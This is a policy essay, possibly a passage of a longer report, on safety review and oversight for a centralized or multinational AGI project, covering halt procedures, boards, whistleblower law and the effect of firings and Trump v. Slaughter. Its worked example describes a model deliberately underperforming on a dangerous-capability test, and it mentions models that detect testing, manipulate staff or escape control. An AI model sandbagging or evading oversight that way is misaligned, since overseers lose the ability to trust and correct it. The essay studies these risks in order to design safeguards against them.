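In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (September 2025), Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse gives several people the power to refuse a dangerous training run, from junior technicians to a board of experts. Hammond did not settle who would have that power inside a secret data centre. Hastings-Woodhouse wrote the paper on a research fellowship, after interviewing specialists in AI safety and governance. She assumes that the US government has moved all AGI development into one project under its direct control, perhaps by using the Defense Production Act, but takes no position on whether it should.

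Hastings-Woodhouse's design for safety review is the fullest in any of the American proposals so far. But almost all the reviewers would work in the executive branch, and President Trump has fired many officials with similar jobs since January 2025.

### The seven features

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes:

- reporting rules, with a safe way for staff to disagree
- procedures for pausing, including fixed checkpoints
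- a board that can forbid risky steps
- internal auditors, and a separate team that estimates risk
- a geopolitics division, which tracks China's progress and plans for crises
- a project to develop ways of verifying international agreements
- a plan for using AI to automate the project's own research

Hastings-Woodhouse would keep the geopolitics division apart from the people building AGI, who would have a reason to exaggerate how close China was. In Aschenbrenner's example of the three-month delay, the division's analysts would judge whether China had really stolen the weights. They would also prepare for threats of war, a Chinese AGI and a coup by people inside the project.

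Hastings-Woodhouse's plan for automated research deals with the intelligence explosion that Aschenbrenner predicts. If AI made research 30 times faster, people might have to do at least 30 times as much checking, so she wants a hard limit on the speed-up.

### When a team has to report

Technical teams would report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, perhaps every quarter, and also whenever "effective compute" grew by a set amount or a model showed any of a list of dangerous abilities. Effective compute counts better algorithms as well as extra computing power. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that OpenAI's safety framework called for new tests at every doubling, Anthropic's at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold increase.

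How often the project must report depends on how much progress triggers a report. At Aschenbrenner's estimated pace of progress, a doubling rule would produce about three reports a year, and the looser rules one or two. During the intelligence explosion he describes, the doubling rule would require a report about every three weeks, while a quarterly schedule would still require only one every three months.

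The list of abilities would be harder to write. Hastings-Woodhouse found the labs' own frameworks too vague to copy. Only xAI's framework named the tests it would use, and xAI hadn't decided which scores would trigger a response. She would make teams report an ability well before it became dangerous enough to stop work, to give leaders some warning.

For emergencies, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying CRITIC, a system US agencies have used since 1959 to get urgent warnings to the president. In its first year, it cut the usual delay from nine and a half hours to under one hour. Officials now hold exercises in which they try to deliver a message within ten minutes.

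The reports would go to the board, chosen officials in the executive branch, the auditors and the risk team. Congress isn't on the list.

### Dissent and whistleblowing

A technician might also see a dangerous practice that no test would catch, or think a manager had made a bad decision. Several agencies have channels for such complaints, but some channels only make sure that leaders hear them. Hastings-Woodhouse wants a process that must resolve each complaint. Her main example comes from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates civilian nuclear power.

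An NRC employee who thinks a reactor is unsafe can file a "differing professional opinion". A three-person panel reviews it, ideally made up of experts from outside the employee's chain of command, and the employee can appeal. In the AGI project, internal auditors could sit on the panels. Fear of retaliation has often kept people from using these channels, so a surrogate could present the case to keep the employee anonymous.

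Such a process can work as intended without outsiders hearing about the dispute. In 2013 Michael Peck, a former NRC senior inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, argued that the plant should shut down until its owner showed that it could survive earthquakes on newly discovered faults. The NRC rejected his argument. The public found out in 2014, when the Associated Press obtained his confidential report. In a classified AGI project, leaking a report like Peck's could be a crime.

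Whistleblower law would cover the project's staff unevenly. The Whistleblower Protection Act protects federal employees who report "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", and a 2013 law gives contractors similar protection. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that experts disagree about how likely AI catastrophes are and when they might happen, so a researcher could struggle to show that a danger was "specific". She suggests protecting anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely. She also wants Congress to state that the laws cover dissent channels, since no case has tested whether they do.

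Both laws exclude the intelligence agencies, and the 2013 law also excludes their contractors. The Harrises want their project to work with the intelligence agencies from the first day. A researcher's protection could therefore depend on which agency signed the contract, and broader wording wouldn't help anyone the law excludes.

### Who could stop a training run

Any member of the technical staff, however junior, could halt a training run immediately by telling a designated contact, who would carry out the instruction without asking anyone else. Senior staff would take turns as the contact and would stay away from the model during their turn, in case it had learned to manipulate people.

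A longer halt would need approval from more senior people. Within an hour, the technician might have to justify the halt to the audit and risk teams. If those teams found the threat credible, the matter would go to the board and a senior official within several more hours. If the problem was still unresolved by then, the board would decide whether training could resume.

Hastings-Woodhouse takes the idea partly from Toyota, where anyone on the production line can pull a cord to stop it. A spy has more reason to sabotage an AGI project than a car factory, and she accepts that someone could halt training out of malice, but she argues that they could cause only a short delay without senior approval. She also describes a more cautious version, in which staff request a halt and the audit or risk team quickly reviews it. That would be too slow if a model could escape control within minutes, which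 she thinks nobody can rule out.

On paper, the president could also order a halt on his own, for example because a rival was threatening war, but he couldn't restart the project on his own. The data centre would be air-gapped, so he couldn't have a remote off switch and would have to go through the same contact.

### Four checkpoints

The board would also have to approve each model at four points:

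1. Before pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data.
2. Before post-training, which shapes how the model behaves.
3. Before anyone in the project uses the model for research or other work.
4. Before the model gets access to more systems, data or computing power.

At each point the technical team would present a safety case, and the board would vote. Approval would require a supermajority, though Hastings-Woodhouse doesn't say how large. A team that couldn't show its model was safe would have to stop, even if nobody had shown that it was dangerous.

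The NRC similarly requires reactor designers to show that they expect a large core meltdown less than once in 10,000 years. Nobody can calculate a comparable figure for an advanced AI model. Some models can tell when they are being tested, and may hide abilities or behave better than they otherwise would.

Hastings-Woodhouse thinks the project may be able to train very advanced models before anyone can write a convincing safety case for them. She acknowledges that pauses are therefore likely and that her rules would in effect delay AGI. A government that had started the project to beat China would find this hard to accept. Its officials would be tempted to settle for weaker safety cases, so her rules would depend heavily on the board.

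### The board and its models

Hastings-Woodhouse wants a civilian board of technical experts who understand catastrophic AI risks. She warns against choosing members for their publications alone, and cites a survey of 111 AI experts in which most hadn't heard of basic ideas about such risks. An act of Congress would give the board power over new training runs and internal uses of models. Members would get the same access as on-site contractors to data centres, information and staff.

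The board would judge only technical safety, and other officials would decide how to use AGI against rivals or whether to negotiate with them. Hastings-Woodhouse admits that these decisions are hard to separate, because board members who feared losing to China might accept more risk.

She compares the board with three earlier bodies:

| Body | What it oversees | Members | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
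| Interim Committee (1945) | Atomic policy during the Manhattan Project | Civilians, with a panel of four physicists who had no vote | It advised the president |
| Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (since 1988) | The Energy Department's nuclear weapons sites | Up to five nuclear safety experts, whom the Senate confirms | The energy secretary must answer its recommendations but can reject them |
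| Nuclear Regulatory Commission (since 1975) | Civilian reactors and nuclear materials | Five commissioners, whom the Senate confirms | It makes binding rules and grants licences |
| Proposed AGI board | The AGI project | Civilian experts on AI risk | It could forbid training or internal use |

The Interim Committee shows how little scientists can do when they only advise. Its four physicists saw no acceptable alternative to using the bomb on Japan, but many of their colleagues disagreed. In July 1945 Leo Szilard and 69 other scientists signed a petition urging President Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had first refused published surrender terms. They sent it through official channels, and it apparently never reached him.

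The nuclear safety board has more influence, but the Energy Department has turned down some of its recommendations. One, from 2019, was to better protect workers at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina, where an accident could release radioactive tritium.

Hastings-Woodhouse therefore prefers the NRC's binding power. But Congress has mostly kept the NRC away from weapons sites, which resemble a secret AGI project more than power stations do. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power company, is a better precedent. In 1985 it shut all five of its working reactors over safety problems, and it needed the NRC's approval to restart them. One reactor at its Browns Ferry plant stayed closed until 1991. So one part of the government has kept another part's reactors closed for years, though customers could get electricity from other power stations in the meantime. A government that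 believed it was racing for AGI would feel it had no such alternative.

### The auditors

Below the board, Hastings-Woodhouse wants people who check whether the project follows its own rules and whether they work. If the project were a defence contract, the Defense Department's inspector general could investigate it, demand records and hear from whistleblowers. The defence secretary can block some investigations on national security grounds, but Congress must then get an explanation within 30 days.

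The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, could also examine the project. It is the only reviewer in the design outside the executive branch. In 2021 it reported on Operation Warp Speed, the Covid-19 vaccine partnership.

Neither office is likely to have the technical expertise, so Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a special inspector general for the project, like the ones Congress created for the reconstruction of Afghanistan and the 2008 bank bailout. The inspector general's staff would look for safety methods that seem to work but don't. Anthropic has a team that does this for the company's own methods.

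A separate risk team would estimate the chance of a catastrophe at each checkpoint. The team would have no say in whether the project continues, so it would have less reason to bias its estimates. The estimates would still be rough, because forecasters disagree enormously about AI risk and nobody has a proven method for estimating it.

### A worrying result, step by step

Suppose the project has finished training a model and plans to use it for AI research. A technician notices that the model fails a test of dangerous biological knowledge but does much better when the same questions are presented as routine lab work, so it may be deliberately underperforming on the test.

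If this behaviour is on the list, the technician has to report it. The board, the auditors, the risk team and chosen officials would all hear about it, and an emergency message could reach the president within minutes. The technician could also halt further training.

The technician's manager thinks the test is faulty. The technician files a dissent through a surrogate, and three auditors find the worry reasonable. The safety team then has to convince the board that the model is safe to use, and the risk team adds its own estimate. The board could allow some uses, but suppose it forbids them all.

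The geopolitics division now tells the president that China is only weeks behind. He wants to use the model anyway, but the rules don't allow him to.

So far, nobody outside the executive branch needs to have heard anything. Outsiders could find out later in several ways:

- The Defense Department's inspector general reports to Congress twice a year, and the department publishes the report within another 60 days, minus the secret parts. If the technician found the problem on April 1, Congress might not read about it until the end of November, or the public until late January. An inspector general who finds an especially serious problem can make the department tell Congress within seven days.
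- The GAO could find it in an audit, but someone in Congress would probably have to know enough to ask for one.
- The technician could go to a member of Congress. The 2013 law protects contractors who do this, if it covers the project at all.
- The US government could tell China. If a pause looks likely to last, Hastings-Woodhouse wants the United States to disclose it to China, ideally with evidence that China can verify, and to start work on a treaty.

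Hastings-Woodhouse doesn't say when the American public should hear about a pause, so the Chinese government could know before most members of Congress do. Congress could fix this by adding one sentence to the law creating the board, requiring it to tell a few congressional committees whenever it refuses a safety case. The details could stay classified.

### Where METR would fit

METR could test a model like this today if its developer agreed. In Hastings-Woodhouse's design, METR is mainly a source of staff. She suggests drawing board members from METR, CAISI, and the research groups Redwood Research and FAR.AI, partly because the project may already have drafted many of the labs' own experts. She also suggests METR staff for the audit team.

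A former METR researcher with full access to the weights and training records could learn more than METR usually does now, which would improve the project's own review. But that researcher would work for the project and would need its permission to publish. The design includes no external evaluation, because none of the seven features gives an independent group the right to test a model and report what it finds.

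### Fired inspectors general and regulators

On January 24, 2025, President Trump fired about 17 inspectors general by email, including those at the Defense and Energy departments, the two most likely to house an AGI project. He also fired the special inspector general for Afghanistan, whose office Hastings-Woodhouse uses as a model. The law required him to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons, and he gave neither. In September 2025 a federal judge ruled that the firings were illegal but didn't reinstate the inspectors general, because the president could give notice and fire them again.

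In February 2025 Trump also fired the head of the Office of Special Counsel, which investigates retaliation against federal whistleblowers. So the technician in the example could follow every rule and still depend on officials the president can replace.

Regulators with binding powers have had similar trouble. Trump fired Christopher Hanson, a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), in June 2025. The American Nuclear Society's *House E&C Democratic members question the DOE* (2025) describes a letter in which House Democrats called the firing illegal. By then the Energy Department had lent the NRC a staff member with links to the Department of Government Efficiency, Trump's cost-cutting team. The staff member reportedly told the commission's leaders that they would have to give blanket approval to reactor projects from the Energy and Defense departments. An AGI board would face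 the same pressure if departments seeking its approval could also influence its staff.

### Trump v. Slaughter

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) makes this a legal problem for the board as well as a political one. Rebecca Slaughter was a member of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law. Congress had allowed presidents to fire its members only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Trump fired her in March 2025 because keeping her didn't fit his administration's priorities. On June 29, 2026, the court ruled 6–3 that the firing was lawful and overruled a 1935 decision that had protected such commissioners.

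The majority argued that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must therefore be able to remove the people who use it for him. Voters then know whom to blame. This resembles Aschenbrenner's reason for trusting a government more than a company, but the argument works badly for a secret project, because voters can't blame a president for overruling a safety board if they never hear about it.

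The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can probably now remove the members of dozens of commissions at will. The NRC's commissioners are presumably among them. Federal Reserve governors kept their protection in a separate case decided the same day because the court found that the central bank had its own historical tradition, which an AGI board would lack.

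The court left some room for Congress to protect the jobs of officials at bodies that use no executive power. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board might qualify because it only gives advice, although it describes itself as part of the executive branch. A board that could forbid a government project to train a model would almost certainly be using executive power. Congress could therefore give an AGI board binding authority, or perhaps protect its members' jobs, but probably not both. Hastings-Woodhouse's design needs both, but she published it nine months before the ruling.

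The auditors and the risk team may be no safer from being fired. The court didn't decide whether presidents can directly fire lower-ranking officials whom a department head appoints. But Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia University, said in the ABA Journal that the majority's language was "extraordinarily broad" and could give Trump direct control over virtually all federal employees.

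### The nuclear safety board with one member

A president can also weaken a board by leaving its seats empty. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board needs three of its five members for a quorum. Shetty (2025), in *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk*, reports that the board fell to two members in January 2025 and to one that October, when the acting chairman's term ended. He had to leave before anyone replaced him because, as GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025) explains, Congress had restricted members from serving past their terms.

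According to The Spokesman-Review, the board loses its power to issue formal recommendations after a year without a quorum and can then offer little more than nonbinding advice. That year ended in January 2026. In November, the Arms Control Association's *Virtual Briefing* (2026) said the White House still hadn't nominated enough members.

The remaining member, Patricia Lee, has also had trouble getting information. The board is legally entitled to "prompt and unfettered access" to whatever it considers necessary. In April, Lee (2026) asked the energy secretary to explain within 30 days how the department would handle unmet requests. By July the secretary hadn't replied. DNFSB (2026) then told Congress that its access problems were the worst in its history, and listed eight requests that the department had explicitly refused in six months.

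Some of the refusals would be easy to imagine in an AGI project. The department stopped sending one set of weekly reports because they were "pre-decisional". It withheld expert reviews behind two permanent exemptions from nuclear safety rules, saying the reviews were for internal use. The board said the access problems had also prevented it from reviewing electrical testers at the Pantex Plant in Texas, which are meant to keep stray electricity away from nuclear explosives. Neugeboren (2026), in *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access to Nevada's nuclear site*, reports that the department also refused to share schedules of highly hazardous activities.

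This happened while the department was increasing production, when a safety board has the most to check. The Arms Control Association says that during the Cold War the government kept independent reviewers out of the weapons plants to maximize output, and workers and nearby communities suffered serious harm.

The public knows about the refusals because the law requires the board to report them to Congress every six months. Hastings-Woodhouse gives her board similar access but no duty to report refusals. That duty would be worth adding, since even a board with one member and hardly any power can still report them.

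### What Congress could still do

Under Slaughter, Congress cannot protect the members of a powerful board from removal, but it may still be able to protect the board's vote by setting quorum and supermajority rules, which the Congressional Research Service notes it can do. These rules suit Hastings-Woodhouse's design well because the project would need the board's approval to continue.

Suppose the AGI board had five seats, with no more than three for one party, and approval took four votes. A president who fired the two members from the other party would have only three votes left, so the project would have to wait until the Senate confirmed someone else. By contrast, the Energy Department can keep working when the nuclear safety board loses its quorum. Congress would have to require four votes even when seats are empty and forbid temporary appointments, or the president could easily get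 around the four-vote rule.

The Senate might confirm two loyalists. The president might also ignore the rule, and few people in a secret project would know enough to sue.

Congress could also have its own reviewers. The U.S. Supreme Court said that Congress may create independent agencies to help with its own work, as long as it doesn't "foist" them on the president. An office like the GAO, with staff who can test AI models, could examine the project and report to Congress. It couldn't halt a training run, but Congress could refuse to pay for the next one. The office would need access to the data centre, and Congress would do best to make that a condition of the project's first budget, because the president could veto any new conditions once the project existed.

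### Whether one project is easier to halt

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher oppose a national project but think it could help with safety in another way, by making a halt easier. The government would already control the computers and know who the researchers were, so it wouldn't have to persuade several companies to stop at once.

Hastings-Woodhouse also argues that a private lab that pauses may lose customers to one that doesn't. Anthropic's safety policy allowed it to lower its safeguards if a less careful developer was getting ahead. A single project could keep one set of limits without pressure from American rivals, though it would still face competition from China. After the Slaughter ruling, a president who wanted to resume paused development could start by replacing the board.

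A long halt would therefore probably need an agreement with China, and each side would want proof that the other had stopped, which the verification project is meant to make possible. An AI data centre holds no physical trace of whether it has been running permitted or forbidden computations, whereas inspectors can measure how far a country has enriched its uranium. Hastings-Woodhouse wants a national laboratory, perhaps Sandia, to look for other methods, such as monitoring power use or building controls into AI chips. One group of researchers thinks it could develop prototypes of these chip controls in about 18 months, while RAND expects the technology to take several years.

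Hastings-Woodhouse would put the verification work outside the core project, where staff would need less strict clearances and could collaborate with foreigners. American and Soviet scientists collaborated in 1988, when they tested ways of measuring each other's nuclear explosions to check compliance with a treaty limiting the size of nuclear tests. Independent AI researchers could join the verification project more easily than any other part of her design, but they would study chips and electricity and wouldn't need to see the AGI project's models.

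## Multinational versions of the project

After *Trump v. Slaughter*, a US president could probably dismiss almost anyone who reviews an American AGI project from inside the executive branch, but could not dismiss a British or Japanese official reviewing a joint project. This is one of the better arguments for building AGI with other countries, although the people who propose joint projects care more about sharing costs and keeping any one country from dominating the rest.

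More governments could bring three kinds of check:

- Partner governments could watch one another.
- An international inspectorate could examine the project with its own staff, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does at nuclear sites.
- Independent researchers, who work for neither the project nor its member governments, could test the models and publish the results.

The main proposals rely mostly on partner governments. None of them guarantees independent researchers access to the most powerful models.

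### MAGIC, a single laboratory for the world

Hausenloy and colleagues propose a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC) with a monopoly on advanced AI. Member countries would require cloud companies to refuse any training run outside MAGIC that used more than 10^24 arithmetic operations. Training GPT-4 took roughly 20 times as many, by common estimates. Members would check each other's enforcement of the ban.

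"Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)" argues that testing a finished model comes too late, because a model could become dangerous during training. MAGIC would monitor each training run constantly and abort it at signs of danger. It would start with models about as capable as GPT-4, try to prove them safe, and only then build stronger ones. If it couldn't prove a model safe, it would stop and wait for a breakthrough. A laboratory without rivals could be this strict, but the proposal doesn't say who would judge the proof.

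MAGIC's site would be off the internet and might be in a neutral country such as Singapore. Scientists would work in separate compartments, accept monitoring of their private lives, and risk prison if they broke their non-disclosure agreements. Non-compete clauses would keep them out of similar AI projects after they left. Depending on what counts as similar, this could stop them from joining METR.

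Hausenloy and colleagues concede that centralizing and suppressing safety research could be inefficient, and that many groups with different approaches would probably make faster progress. As a fallback, they suggest fewer than ten coordinated labs, each with its own scientific direction, though this would be somewhat less secure. Having several labs would also help with review, since one could try to reproduce another's results.

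The MAGIC proposal also concedes that including more countries may conflict with security. Many countries would join the ban, but only carefully selected people would do the most advanced research. MAGIC would vet its findings before sharing them, even with researchers from member countries, so most member governments would know little about what happened inside.

The MAGIC proposal says very little about outside review. It mentions an auditor like the IAEA only as one of the institutions that "could be complementary" to MAGIC. National regulators would regularly audit medium-sized models that companies trained outside MAGIC. As in Hammond's tiers, audits are guaranteed for models just below the most powerful ones, but not for the most powerful models themselves.

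Hausenloy and colleagues quote Anthropic's chief executive saying that developers have to release a model to a million people before they discover some of its abilities. They use this to show how poorly developers understand their models. His point is also an argument against a sealed site, where a million people will never try the model.

### Forethought's project led by democracies

*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the research nonprofit Forethought, sets out a plan with a draft treaty. It borrows its design from Intelsat, the organization that built the first global satellite communications network from 1964. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) argues that both the United States and its allies gained more from Intelsat than they would have if the US had acted alone.

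The AGI project would have nine founding members. Five are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence as the "Five Eyes". The other four would be the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, included because the chip industry depends on them. China could join later as an ordinary member. The project would hire one or more companies to build AGI, and members would need its approval to train very large models outside it.

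The US would get 52% of the votes and the other eight founders 15% between them. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the US could make them alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders, so any four founders could block one.

Investors could buy another 23% of the equity, but companies would get no votes. If companies bought the full 23% and the project counted only voting shares, the US would have about 68% of the votes. The rule about founders would then be the only restraint on the US.

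Major decisions include when to deploy a model, when to release its weights, and what limits to put on the values that developers train into it. They do not include starting or pausing a training run. The members would have to agree on a "responsible scaling policy", which ties safety measures to a model's abilities and could restrict training. Without such a restriction, the US could face Aschenbrenner's choice about a three-month delay and go ahead even if every partner objected.

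### Splitting the weights

Forethought worries that the US might seize the project once it had built AGI. The project would therefore encrypt the model weights and divide them among the founders, so nobody could decrypt them unless six founders agreed.

A footnote in the newsletter version, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, suggests a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. Suppose the project locks the weights with a secret number, *s*. It picks five more numbers at random and uses them to define a curve:

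f(x) = s + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + a₄x⁴ + a₅x⁵

Each founder gets one point on the curve. Only one curve of this kind passes through any six points, so six founders can combine their points, work out the curve and find *s*. Five founders learn nothing about *s*, because for every possible value of *s* there is a curve that fits their five points.

Under this rule, six founders could unlock the weights without the US, which the US government might not accept. The method also protects the weights only while nobody is using them. A data centre normally has to decrypt a model to run it, and half of the project's computing power would be in the US.

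For this reason, the leaders of all the founding members would also have kill switches for the data centres. According to the proposal, the US probably wouldn't accept this either. In an alternative version, each founding member would own some of the chips and could destroy them if it thought the others were breaking the agreement.

These powers are much stronger than any that the American proposals give to people outside the US government. But a founder needs to know that something is wrong before it can use them sensibly. The draft treaty requires extensive testing for loss of control and for whether the AGI could help with catastrophic attacks, but it doesn't specify who would do the testing or see the results. So New Zealand's prime minister could have a switch to turn off an AGI that no New Zealander had tested.

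The author has become more hesitant about the whole idea since writing the plan, partly because ordinary commercial incentives now seem more likely to solve alignment.

### An allied partnership under American leadership

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a partnership between the US government, its democratic allies and leading AI and chip companies. Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge University, ranks this against a private project and a national one on seven properties:

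| Property | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | National | Allied | Private |
| Safety | Allied | National | Private |
| Legitimacy | Allied | National | Private |
| Avoiding a race | Allied | Private | National |
| Avoiding conflict | Allied | Private | National |
| Resistance to misuse | Allied | Private | National |
| Feasibility | Private | National | Allied |

A national project may be the most secure because a government can impose strict rules on its staff and sites. But other countries might fear that it would use AGI against them and respond by racing or threatening conflict. Its leaders could also use it to undermine democracy at home. The rankings are Belfield's own judgements, and he says people who study AI governance don't agree on them.

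His model is the F-35 fighter jet programme, in which allies paid for different levels of access and influence. The programme is also notorious for delays and cost overruns. In the AI partnership, the US government would probably notify and consult its allies, then decide for itself.

Allies could still object or leave. Leaving is a serious threat while the project depends on Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories for its chips, but less serious once the US has the chips or the AGI.

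Belfield argues that consulting allies would by itself make the project safer. American officials would need evidence to keep their allies' support, such as risk assessments before a training run and test results before deployment. They would also find it harder to hide a training run. They could give China redacted results to reassure it that they weren't preparing a surprise attack.

This is plausible, but the allies would be reading the project's own results. Elsewhere in the paper, Belfield describes chips that would start a training run only after several parties had approved it cryptographically. He compares this to handing out vetoes, but he doesn't give the allies such a veto over the partnership.

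Belfield also takes the dangers of secrecy seriously. In the 1950s, American officials wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was ahead in bombers and then in missiles, and secrecy made these beliefs harder to check. He wants the partnership to encourage internal debate, protect whistleblowers, and accept strong oversight by Congress and the courts, though a purely American project could adopt the same safeguards.

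### A European CERN for AI

CERN is the physics laboratory near Geneva that European countries fund together. The post *A CERN for AI is a distraction* cites a count of 14 proposals and three existing projects that have used the label "CERN for AI". Some would build powerful models, while others would only test them.

*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, proposes a multinational laboratory to develop trustworthy general-purpose AI. EU countries would found it with close partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada, and it would cost €30–35 billion over its first three years.

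*CERN for AI*, an earlier report from the centre by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, called for openness "where responsible" and security "where necessary". The blueprint turns this into two security tiers. Universities and companies across Europe could take part in lower-tier research. In-house teams would handle work with military or other dangerous uses, often in secure buildings and with very limited outside collaboration.

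Petropoulos and colleagues make transparency the default. They want whistleblower protections, public safety assessments, and disclosure of what models can do, including models still in training. A team that hid information without a clear security reason could lose its programme.

Politicians from the member countries would sit on the governing board, with votes partly weighted by investment. Two boards of independent experts would advise them:

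- The Mission Alignment Board would audit the laboratory's most important decisions. It would publish parts of the audits, and managers couldn't influence them.
- The Scaling and Deployment Board would advise on releasing models and audit whether the laboratory followed its safety rules. It would also help write those rules, so it would partly be auditing its own work.

The experts would be independent of the laboratory's director, but the politicians would appoint or approve them, and no formal outside body would oversee the politicians. Still, these boards come closer to external evaluation than anything in the other multinational plans.

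European law might fill part of the gap. The proposal favours setting up the laboratory as a Joint Undertaking, a type of EU partnership whose accounts the European Court of Auditors checks. The EU's AI Act also lets the European Commission test general-purpose models, with independent experts if necessary. But the Act exempts models that a developer builds only for scientific research. The Commission might also have a seat on the laboratory's board, so it could be testing models from a laboratory it helps govern.

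European governments have started a similar project on a much smaller scale. The French presidency announced EFAI, a public-private research initiative, on December 2, 2026, in *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). Seven countries are backing the non-profit laboratory, which has public computing time and €800 million in private commitments over five years, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026). Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports that initial funding is over €1 billion, about a thirtieth of what the blueprint asks for, and that work is expected to start in the second quarter of 2027.

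### The five questions

| Design | Who reviews | Access | Independent of | Power to stop work | Freedom to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Apparently its own staff | Presumably full | Nobody specified | MAGIC itself would abort dangerous training | Only what MAGIC has vetted |
| Forethought's project | Unnamed testers | Not specified | Not specified, though eight founders don't answer to Washington | Any four founders could block deployment; each would have kill switches | Not specified |
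| Belfield's partnership | The project, perhaps with an international agency | Allies would see some results | Allies don't answer to Washington | The US decides; allies could leave | Perhaps redacted results |
| CERN for AI | Two expert boards | Enough to audit major decisions and safety rules | The director, but not the member governments | They advise; member governments decide | Parts of some audits |

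### Whether governments would watch each other

Brazil and Argentina set up a joint agency in 1991 to check each other's nuclear programmes, and each country's inspectors have visited the other's nuclear sites since then. None of the four AI designs clearly provides for partners to send their own inspectors to each other's sites.

Governments that run a secret project together would have common reasons to keep it secret. The agreement behind the Five Eyes dates from 1946, and the British and American governments didn't publish it until 2010. Intelligence partners normally need permission to pass on each other's secrets, and some governments apply this rule even to their own oversight bodies. A British parliamentary committee might therefore need American consent to read about a failed safety test in a joint project.

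If Britain joined the project, the UK AI Security Institute could get much better access to the models. But it would then work for one of the project's owners, and British ministers who had spent billions on AGI might not want it to publish bad news.

Belfield replies that such an expensive programme would cause public debate in several countries. Some parliaments would probably ask better questions than others, and an election might bring in a government that opposed the project. The public would learn more from this about the project's budget and purpose than about its test results.

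### An inspectorate

Separately from the partnership, Belfield proposes an International AI Agency that would set safety standards, check that companies and countries followed them, and help share the benefits of AI. He suggests that it could also oversee the allied project. The agency would have no model of its own to defend. It could begin by comparing what companies do with what they promised, and later send inspectors to test models inside data centres.

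An auditor could do some checks remotely. In one method Belfield describes, the auditor sends mathematical challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip busy with a secret training run wouldn't answer in time. The auditor would learn whether the chip was in use but not what it was computing. This could reveal a hidden training run, though not whether the resulting model was safe.

The IAEA is a limited precedent for outside inspection of an American-led AGI project. The US voluntarily lets the agency inspect civilian nuclear sites, but excludes activities of direct importance to national security. An AGI project would have more in common with the weapons laboratories, which the agency doesn't inspect.

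*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes an inspectorate but no joint project. A technical body would carry out "challenge inspections" of suspected violations, but a council of member governments would have to approve each one. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a stronger rule: a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of that treaty's own council votes to stop it. No country has ever requested a challenge inspection under the convention, so countries may not make much use of even a strong right to inspect.

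### Independent researchers

The CERN blueprint offers independent researchers the most access. They could join lower-tier programmes, and the laboratory would initially publish its model weights so that anyone could test the models. As models became more dangerous, the laboratory would license them only to approved companies, and it would later run the most dangerous ones itself. The blueprint also proposes deciding in advance when new abilities should lead to wider security clearances or tighter central control.

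Belfield wants independent testing of companies' models under domestic law, but doesn't explicitly extend that testing to the partnership. In Hastings-Woodhouse's verification project, foreign researchers would study chips and electricity rather than the models.

However, Belfield's plan could make it easier for outside evaluators to get access, because the partnership might give copies of a model's weights to licensed companies or public agencies in each member country. If the US government refused to let METR test the model, the British or Japanese licence holder might still agree, provided its licence allowed this. Several organizations could then grant access, whereas only one could in a national project. Each of them would also hold a copy of the weights that someone could steal.

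### Whether each partner adds a leak

In the forum discussion of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, one commenter thought a multinational project would find it "hard, if not impossible" to stop its technology from spreading, and that this might be enough to rule out the idea. The Manhattan Project had a leak of this kind. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born British citizen, passed atomic bomb secrets to the Soviet Union. He had come to Los Alamos with the British mission, whose members the British government had vetted.

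Belfield points out that several of the other atomic spies were American. The US already shares some of its most sensitive intelligence with allies, and he would put the partnership's computers in the United States, with American agencies in charge of security and vetting. That is a good answer to the concern that an ally's scientist could spy on the project, as Fuchs did, but those agencies could also refuse entry to an allied official who asked too many questions.

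The forum discussion of the Intelsat report suggests limiting membership and requiring strong security from members and contractors. Intelsat shared all its technical information, but an AGI project could give its founders only encrypted pieces of the weights. The discussion also suggests that countries inside the project would have less reason to build their own AGI and perhaps release it to everyone. It adds that some spread might even be good, because it would keep power from concentrating.

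Petropoulos and colleagues propose suspending or expelling any member that shares technology without permission. This might deter a government, but it wouldn't get the technology back.

Encrypted pieces would protect the weights from a dishonest partner, but they wouldn't protect the algorithmic secrets that Aschenbrenner worries about. The security of those secrets depends more on how many people know the methods than on how many governments have a vote. If each of the other eight founders in Forethought's plan sent two testers, the project would have to admit only 16 more people, and none of them would need to know its training methods.

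## Public ownership of AI companies

In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill that would give the American public half of every large AI company. That same month President Trump talked about taking smaller stakes, and in October the journalist Spencer Ackerman argued that the government should take full ownership of the companies. They worry less about China than about a few rich people owning a technology that could change everyone's life.

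Sanders's bill would give the public votes and board seats at the labs. It would not give the public the right to test a model, delay a release or publish a test result, so the public's power over safety would depend mostly on ordinary company law.

### How the tax would work

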